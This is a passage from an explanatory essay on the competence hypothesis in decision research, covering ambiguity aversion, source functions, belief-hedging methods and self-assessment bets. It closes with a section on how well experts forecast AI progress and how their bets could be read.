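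The points were worth no money in any of the three experiments, although Goodie and Young report similar results with payment in unpublished work. They suggest that people may accept a poor bet for the chance to learn a skill that will be useful later. That could make sense in everyday life, but not in these experiments, because students saw the correct answer whether or not they accepted the bet. If a desire to learn explains the result, the students must have been acting on a habit formed outside the experiments.

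Control also doesn't explain all of the 1991 results. People can learn to predict both politics and football, so a preference for control wouldn't lead them to choose their strong area over their weak one. It would also lead them to prefer bets in their weak area to a lottery, but the students in the fourth experiment ranked the lottery slightly higher.

Goodie and Young respond that those students were unusual, since fewer than a quarter of the people screened had qualified, and that the students may have felt especially weak in their weak area. This is a good reason to doubt that most people would show an effect of the same size, but less reason to doubt that the effect exists, because a test of felt competence needs people who feel much more competent in one area than in another.

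In *Ability, chance, and ambiguity aversion*, Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010) tried to separate ability from ambiguity. They first asked 47 students to imagine choosing between a lottery with a 70% chance of winning and a pop culture quiz, each for a $100 prize. A computer would pick one of two sets of quiz questions at random, one that 50% of students could answer perfectly and one that 90% could. The quiz therefore also offered an average 70% chance of winning, but 33 of the 47 students chose the lottery, even though students at the university generally considered their knowledge of pop culture above average.

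They then ran two experiments with real prizes, in which students chose among a chance game with uncertain odds and two games of ability.

| Choice | Knowledge tests (153 students) | Spelling test (250 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance game | 24 | 93 |
| Ability game, less ambiguous | 89 | 109 |
| Ability game, more ambiguous | 40 | 48 |

In both experiments, students who chose an ability game tended to pick the less ambiguous one. This suggests that people still dislike ambiguity when their own ability affects the outcome. The evidence that they prefer ability to chance is less consistent. Since two of the three games involved ability, students choosing at random would pick an ability game 67% of the time. In the first experiment 84% of students picked one, but in the second only 63% did.

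Klein and colleagues did not match the odds to each student's own judgment, the same weakness as in Howell's dart experiment. In the spelling experiment, students who expected higher scores were more likely to choose an ability game, perhaps because they thought they had a better chance of winning it.

### Knowable and random outcomes

Fox and colleagues argue that ignorance discourages people from betting mainly when the answer seems knowable. They call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge, and aleatory if it comes from randomness. If part of the outcome is random, a bettor who knows little can still get lucky, and a loss reflects less on what they know.

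They tested this by adding a third bet to Ellsberg's problem. People could bet on the colour of a ball drawn from a 50–50 box, on the colour of a ball drawn from a box with an unknown mix of 101 red and black balls, or on which colour was more common in such a box. The third bet involves no random draw, so it depends only on a fact the bettor doesn't know.

Suppose the unknown box holds 60 red balls and 41 black ones. Someone who picks black has about a 41% chance of winning a single-draw bet, but no chance of winning the majority bet. Someone who picks red has about a 59% chance of winning the single-draw bet and is certain to win the majority bet. If the bettor has no reason to favour either colour, both bets offer a 50% chance overall.

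Fox and colleagues predicted that people who avoid Ellsberg's unknown box would prefer the draw to the majority bet. Under a rival theory, people avoid the box because it involves two stages of uncertainty, the mix of colours and then the draw, so they should prefer the majority bet, which has only one. Among people who preferred the 50–50 box to both alternatives, 65% of 113 online participants preferred the draw to the majority bet. In a larger study of German students with €50 gift cards as prizes, 56% of 315 did. Both results favour Fox and colleagues' account, but the majority in the second study is fairly small.

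They then looked at how these choices vary with felt knowledge. In Münster, Germany, 721 people chose between betting that bookmakers currently favoured Cologne in an upcoming football match and betting that Cologne would win it. These people also chose between the opposites of these two bets. Preferring the match bet both times violates the rules of probability in the same way as avoiding Ellsberg's unknown box. Of those whose choices were inconsistent with expected utility, 68% bet on the match both times and 32% on the bookmakers' view both times. People who felt they knew more about the match were less likely to bet on it both times.

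The next study varied the difficulty of a question directly. Fox and colleagues gave 132 students either an easy or a hard question about which of two German states was larger. The students could win €100 if their answer was right, or choose an option with a 90% chance of the prize if they were right and a 10% chance if they were wrong. For someone with a probability *p* of being right, the second option has a winning chance of

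.9*p* + .1(1 − *p*) = .1 + .8*p*,

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is above 50%. Still, 36% of students with the easy question and 55% with the hard one chose it.

Some of this difference may arise because the second option reduced the chance of winning less for students with the hard question. On average, students put their chance of being right at 76% for the easy question and 65% for the hard one. At those figures, the second option lowers the chance of winning by about five percentage points for the easy question and three for the hard one. But the smaller reduction doesn't explain why anyone who was more than 50% confident would choose the second option at all. Fox and colleagues argue that students were willing to give up some chance of winning so that the result would depend less on what they knew.

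Describing an option differently also changed how many people chose it. In another study, 404 people said whether the Amazon or the Nile was longer, and then chose between similar options. When the worse option was described as a 90% chance of winning if they were right and a 10% chance if they were wrong, 47% chose it. When it was described as having a 10% chance of switching their answer, only 8% chose it, although the odds were identical. Fox and colleagues think the second description made the random part feel less like luck. A simpler explanation is that it made the disadvantage easier to see, because few people who think they are probably right would want their answer switched.

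Fox and colleagues preregistered all but the first of their six studies. The paper may not have appeared in a journal, as Tannenbaum's website still listed it as a working paper in September 2025. It gives better evidence about why people avoid bets when they feel ignorant than about why they might seek them when they feel knowledgeable. In the question about German states, for example, confident students tended to bet on their answer alone, but that option also had better odds.

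### Replication

None of these studies directly replicates Heath and Tversky's 1991 experiments. Goodie and Young came close by having students bet on their own answers, but the alternative was a sure outcome or no bet instead of a matched lottery. Klein and colleagues tested a related question without equating the judged odds. The experiments on observers and comparative ignorance mostly used Ellsberg's boxes, and Yiu's preregistered study replicated the 1986 work by Curley and colleagues. A web search found no preregistered direct replication of the 1991 experiments.

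## Separating belief from preference in bets and expert forecasts

Heath and Tversky took people's stated probabilities as their beliefs and attributed to preference whatever those probabilities did not explain. Later researchers have tried to infer both beliefs and preferences from choices alone, using a model in which the same belief can produce a different willingness to bet on different topics.

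### Source functions

A source of uncertainty is a family of events that come from the same kind of process, such as football results or draws from one urn. Suppose a bet pays *x* if event *E* happens and nothing otherwise. If *E* belongs to source S, the bet is worth

*w*ₛ(*P*(*E*)) × *u*(*x*).

Here *P*(*E*) is the person's probability for the event, and *u*(*x*) is how much they value the prize. The source function *w*ₛ turns the probability into a weight that rises from 0 for an impossible event to 1 for a certain one. Under expected utility, the weight equals the probability for every source. A person has a source preference if they give events from one source more weight than equally probable events from another.

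The prices from the fifth experiment of 1991 give a rough idea of the weights. Students valued bets with a $15 prize at an average of $7.12 for familiar subjects and $5.96 for unfamiliar ones. If utility is linear, so that $10 is worth twice as much as $5, the average weights are 7.12/15, or about 0.47, and 5.96/15, or about 0.40. Under expected utility, the weights of a proposition and its opposite would add up to 1. Each average covers both, so the sums here are about 0.95 for familiar subjects and 0.79 for unfamiliar ones.

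The totals depend heavily on the assumption about utility. If utility instead rises with the square root of money, a price of $7.12 implies a weight of 0.69 and a price of $5.96 implies a weight of 0.63, and both totals are well above 1. Familiar subjects still get more weight, but we can no longer say that the students undervalued both kinds of bet.

### Preference and sensitivity

Someone might treat a 50% chance of winning a bet on an unfamiliar subject as no better than a 45% chance on a familiar one. Gutierrez and Kemel (2024), in *Measuring natural source dependence*, call the five-point difference a source premium, the chance of winning that a person will give up to bet on the source they prefer. Because they measure it in probability rather than money or weights, they can compare people who feel differently about risk.

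People can also be less sensitive to changes in probability in an unfamiliar subject than in a familiar one. Suppose someone treats a 20% chance like 35% and an 80% chance like 65% in an unfamiliar subject, but takes familiar probabilities at face value. This person will prefer the unfamiliar subject for long shots and the familiar one for favourites. They have no overall preference between the two, since their weights for betting on and against an unfamiliar event, .35 and .65, still add up to 1.

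Heath and Tversky tested the regression hypothesis that people are less sensitive to their own stated probabilities than to a lottery's odds. Lower sensitivity helps explain why people often prefer ambiguous bets when the chance of winning is very low.

The results of the fourth experiment of 1991 fit a preference for strong subjects better than low sensitivity to probability in weak ones, though low sensitivity could in principle explain them too. The students bet on predicted winners, which they rated at 50% or more, and in that range either low sensitivity or dislike of a weak subject would make bets on it less attractive. But if low sensitivity were the cause, the gap between strong and weak subjects should have been small near 50% and wider at 80% or 90%, and the rankings varied little with judged probability.

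### Measuring beliefs through choices

Pairs of opposite bets, like those in the fifth experiment of 1991, separate belief from preference. Gutierrez and Kemel give the example of an investor who would rather bet on a domestic share than on a foreign one, whether the bet is on a rise or a fall. A liking for bets on the domestic share can explain both choices, but beliefs alone cannot.

To measure beliefs precisely, researchers can compare bets within a single source. They might split tomorrow's possible temperatures in Paris at a point where the person doesn't care which side to bet on. Because both sides have the same source function, the person must consider each 50% likely. Splitting each half again in the same way gives events the person considers 25% likely, and so on, without the person ever having to state a probability.

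Another method, belief hedging, divides the possibilities into three events and asks people about bets on and against each one. Suppose someone gives the three events probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, and for this source of uncertainty finds a bet with probability *p* of winning as attractive as a lottery with a winning chance of .05 + .8*p*. The researcher sees only the matching lotteries, not the person's probabilities.

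| Event | Lottery matching a bet on it | Lottery matching a bet against it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 21% | 69% |
| Second | 29% | 61% |
| Third | 45% | 45% |
| Total | 95% | 175% |

The probabilities of the three events must add up to 1, and those of their opposites to 2. If the matching chance for an event with probability *p* is *c* + *sp*, the two totals are 3*c* + *s* and 3*c* + 2*s*, whatever the person believes about each event. Subtracting the first total from the second gives *s* = .8, and then *c* = .05. The person's probability for the first event is therefore (.21 − .05)/.8 = .2. For an event this person considers 50% likely, the matching lottery has only a 45% chance of winning, so the person would give up five percentage points to bet on the lottery instead.

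Gutierrez and Kemel prefer such methods to asking for probabilities directly, partly because stated probabilities for an event and its opposite may not add up to 100%. They also point out that scoring rules generally assume people are neutral towards risk and ambiguity. This weakens Heath and Tversky's argument that a scoring rule made their students' stated probabilities trustworthy, since the students' feelings about the source could also affect the probabilities they state under the rule.

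The newer methods, such as belief hedging, assume that each person has consistent probabilities within a source. If someone sees little reason to believe either a claim about Las Vegas or its opposite, a researcher using belief hedging will measure low weights and attribute them to the person's attitude toward the source. Whether that person dislikes the subject or has inconsistent beliefs depends partly on how the model defines belief.

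### Familiar and foreign sources

Gutierrez and Kemel applied these methods to three datasets, each with a local and a foreign source. Study A reused an earlier experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues, in which 62 people valued bets on the temperature in Paris and in a foreign city that varied from person to person. Half of them had a chance of being paid. In study B, 94 people bet on the approval ratings of Emmanuel Macron and Donald Trump, and each had a one-in-ten chance that one of their choices would count, for up to €100. Study C was an online survey of 201 people about temperatures in Paris and Belgrade, with imaginary prizes of €20.

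The table shows how many percentage points of winning chance the average person would give up to bet on the local source instead of a foreign event with a 50% probability. The ranges are 95% credible intervals. The last column shows the change in the local probability that has the same effect as a ten-point rise in the foreign probability.

| Data | Premium for local source | Range | Local equivalent of ten foreign points |
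|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, everyone | 1.4 | −3.6 to 6.5 | 10.0 |
| Study A, paid half | 5.2 | 1.5 to 8.8 | 12.1 |
| Study B | 13.9 | 8.6 to 18.9 | 6.5 |
| Study C | 3.0 | 1.6 to 4.3 | 9.5 |

The average person preferred the local source in studies B and C and in the paid half of study A, but study A as a whole shows no clear average preference. Preferences also varied a lot between people. About 20% of the people in study B and 30% in study C preferred the foreign source. In study A, about a third treated a 50% chance as at least 15 points better or worse than it was, depending on the source, but these preferences largely cancelled out. Sensitivity also varied, with people in studies B and C reacting less to changes in the foreign probabilities and the paid participants in study A reacting more.

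These measurements of source preference are careful, but they test the competence hypothesis less directly. The researchers assumed that people would find the local source more familiar, and the analysis does not use ratings of how much people felt they knew. The largest premium comes from the comparison of two presidents, where feelings about Trump or Macron could make a bet more or less appealing. The average premium was three points for the temperatures in Paris and Belgrade, which probably stir less emotion.

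### Source theory

Researchers had fitted source functions to data for years without a theory of when people's choices allow it. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2023) provide one in *Source Theory*. They use Savage's framework and infer probabilities from choices as he did, but require those probabilities to be consistent only within each source. A person can therefore have sensible beliefs about both football and an urn, and still bet on them differently.

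Baillon and colleagues define source preference without mentioning probabilities. A person prefers football to an urn as a source if, whenever they find a bet on a football result and a bet on a draw from the urn equally attractive, they find a bet against the football result at least as attractive as a bet against the draw. Heath and Tversky looked for the same pattern when they compared prices for opposite bets. Baillon and colleagues also formally define low sensitivity, and prove that the function Gutierrez and Kemel used to compare sources captures both source preference and low sensitivity.

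Source theory does not predict which sources people will prefer, and nothing in its mathematics favours familiar ones. Baillon and colleagues usually let the researcher decide what counts as a source. They cite a 1995 study in which Tversky and Fox found that basketball fans avoided ambiguity in Ellsberg's urns but sought it in basketball games. Source theory can represent this with a separate weighting function for each source. The competence hypothesis predicts that the function will be higher for the source people feel they know more about.

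We also can't tell from a higher weight why people like a source. The preference could come from credit for being right and blame for being wrong, as Heath and Tversky thought. Suppose an expert believes a prediction has a 60% chance of being right, the prize is $20, and the expert values credit at $2 and blame at −$1. The bet is worth .6 × 22 − .4 × 1 = $12.80 to the expert. A researcher who counts only the money would record a weight of 12.80/20 = .64, although the expert's belief is 60%.

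Larger prizes could help tell these accounts apart. With a $200 prize and the same credit and blame, the recorded weight falls to .604, so the expert's extra willingness to bet almost disappears as a share of the prize. If people really weight familiar probabilities more heavily, that share should stay about the same. This test assumes credit doesn't grow with the prize, which may be wrong for a large and public bet.

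### Bets on one's own performance

Economists often measure confidence much as Ramsey measured belief, by offering people a choice between winning a prize by doing well on a task and winning it in a lottery. But a person who believes their chance of success is 60%, and would accept a chance of winning ten percentage points lower to bet on themselves, will be indifferent between the task and a 70% lottery. If they then succeed 60% of the time, they will look overconfident even though their belief was accurate.

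Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli are among the researchers who have raised this problem, pointing to a preference for control. A replication by Protte (2025), in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, gives some idea of its size. It repeated a 2005 experiment by Hoelzl and Rustichini in which people voted on whether a bonus should go to the better-scoring half of the group on a test or depend on a lottery with a 50% chance for each person. In the original, only 39% voted for the test when it was hard and the money was real, which Hoelzl and Rustichini interpreted as underconfidence.

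In Protte's online version, 74% voted for the test over a lottery in which the number of winners could vary, and 72% voted for it over a lottery with exactly 50 winners out of 100. It is unclear why the result reversed. Protte used word analogies instead of a vocabulary test, and people got about 13 of 20 right, compared with about seven in the original.

People had also predicted their own score and the group's average. Among all 272 participants in the analysis, the votes were as follows.

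| Prediction | Voted for test | Voted for lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Own score above the average | 152 | 22 |
| Own score at or below the average | 40 | 58 |

If people had voted for the test only when they expected to beat the average, 64% would have chosen it, but 71% did. A researcher who read the votes as beliefs would overstate the share of people who thought they were above average by about seven points. The researcher would misjudge a larger share of individuals, because 62 people, or 23%, voted against their own prediction and many of these votes cancelled out in the total. Some of the 62 may have expected to score exactly at the average, in which case neither choice was a mistake.

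When Protte asked for reasons, 17% of those who chose the test mentioned control and 26% said it was right to reward merit. Of those who chose the lottery, 22% wanted everyone to have an equal chance. The concern with fairness is probably due in part to the design, since the winning option applied to the whole group. Someone betting only for themselves has less reason to think about what others deserve.

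### Forecasts about AI

When experts forecast AI progress, we can ask what probabilities they state, how well those probabilities match what happens, and whether the experts would bet on them. The competence hypothesis concerns only their willingness to bet. It doesn't imply that people who feel knowledgeable about AI will expect faster progress or forecast it more accurately.

Large differences in stated beliefs are not evidence for the competence hypothesis, which is about preferences between bets. The AI company Anthropic surveyed its own staff and the US public in August 2026. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff but 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

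The samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults were large, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, and the researchers attribute the gap mainly to different experiences of AI's capabilities. People who expect rapid progress may also be more likely to take a job at an AI company. Both explanations concern what people believe. To find a competence effect, we would need to know whether staff who gave a discovery a 70% chance would rather bet on it than on a lottery with a 70% chance of winning. The 91% figure cannot be used as this probability because it is the share of staff who expected the discovery, not how sure each of them was.

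Accuracy is a separate question. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with about 18 months of results. Superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events) and the general public were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

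Some of the misses were large. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, on a measure by the evaluator METR, but AI reached that point in April. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a major one by the end of 2027. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. But most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment so far.

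This is good evidence that many forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, but it doesn't measure how well calibrated the forecasters are. A single 7% forecast proves little either way. The forecasts Todd examined also depend on the same pace of progress, so a forecaster who misjudged it would miss on several questions at once. Measuring calibration would require probabilities from the same people on many less closely related questions.

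If the competence hypothesis applies to AI, we should be careful about inferring people's beliefs from their bets. Suppose a researcher will pay $62 for a bet that pays $100 if AI passes some test by a certain date, and $46 for the opposite bet. The prices add up to $108, although the two bets together pay exactly $100. If the researcher values each bet at $4 more than its expected winnings, they believe AI has a 58% chance of passing, rather than the 62% or more we might infer from the first bet alone. Conversely, a person who feels ignorant about AI might refuse to pay $62 for the first bet while believing that the chance is 70%.

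Applying the hypothesis to people who make forecasts about AI is an inference from studies of football, elections, quiz questions and temperatures. One could test it by asking AI researchers and experienced forecasters to give probabilities for questions about AI and about a subject they know less well, and to rate how much they feel they know. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance would then choose between betting on it and playing a lottery with a 30% chance of winning. Later, among other questions, they would choose between betting against the event and playing a lottery with a 70% chance of winning.

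Misstating a belief cannot make someone prefer both bets to their matching lotteries. If someone states a chance below 40% but believes it is 40%, they should prefer the bet on the event to its lottery, but prefer the other lottery to the bet against the event. Under the competence hypothesis, people should choose both bets more often in subjects they feel they know, and both lotteries more often in subjects where they feel ignorant. Students in a 1991 study were reluctant to bet against their own answers, so the experiment would need to balance how often forecasters consider the event more likely than not and how often they consider it less likely than not.

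The choice of questions would also matter. Staff at an AI company may be able to influence whether a model passes a test, may know unpublished results, and may hold shares that would gain value if it passes. Each of these could make a bet attractive for reasons other than felt competence. Asking about other companies' models would reduce the first two problems, and offering small prizes on questions with little effect on share prices would reduce the third. Once the events resolved, researchers could use the same data to check whether the forecasters were well calibrated and how much their preferred bets had cost them.
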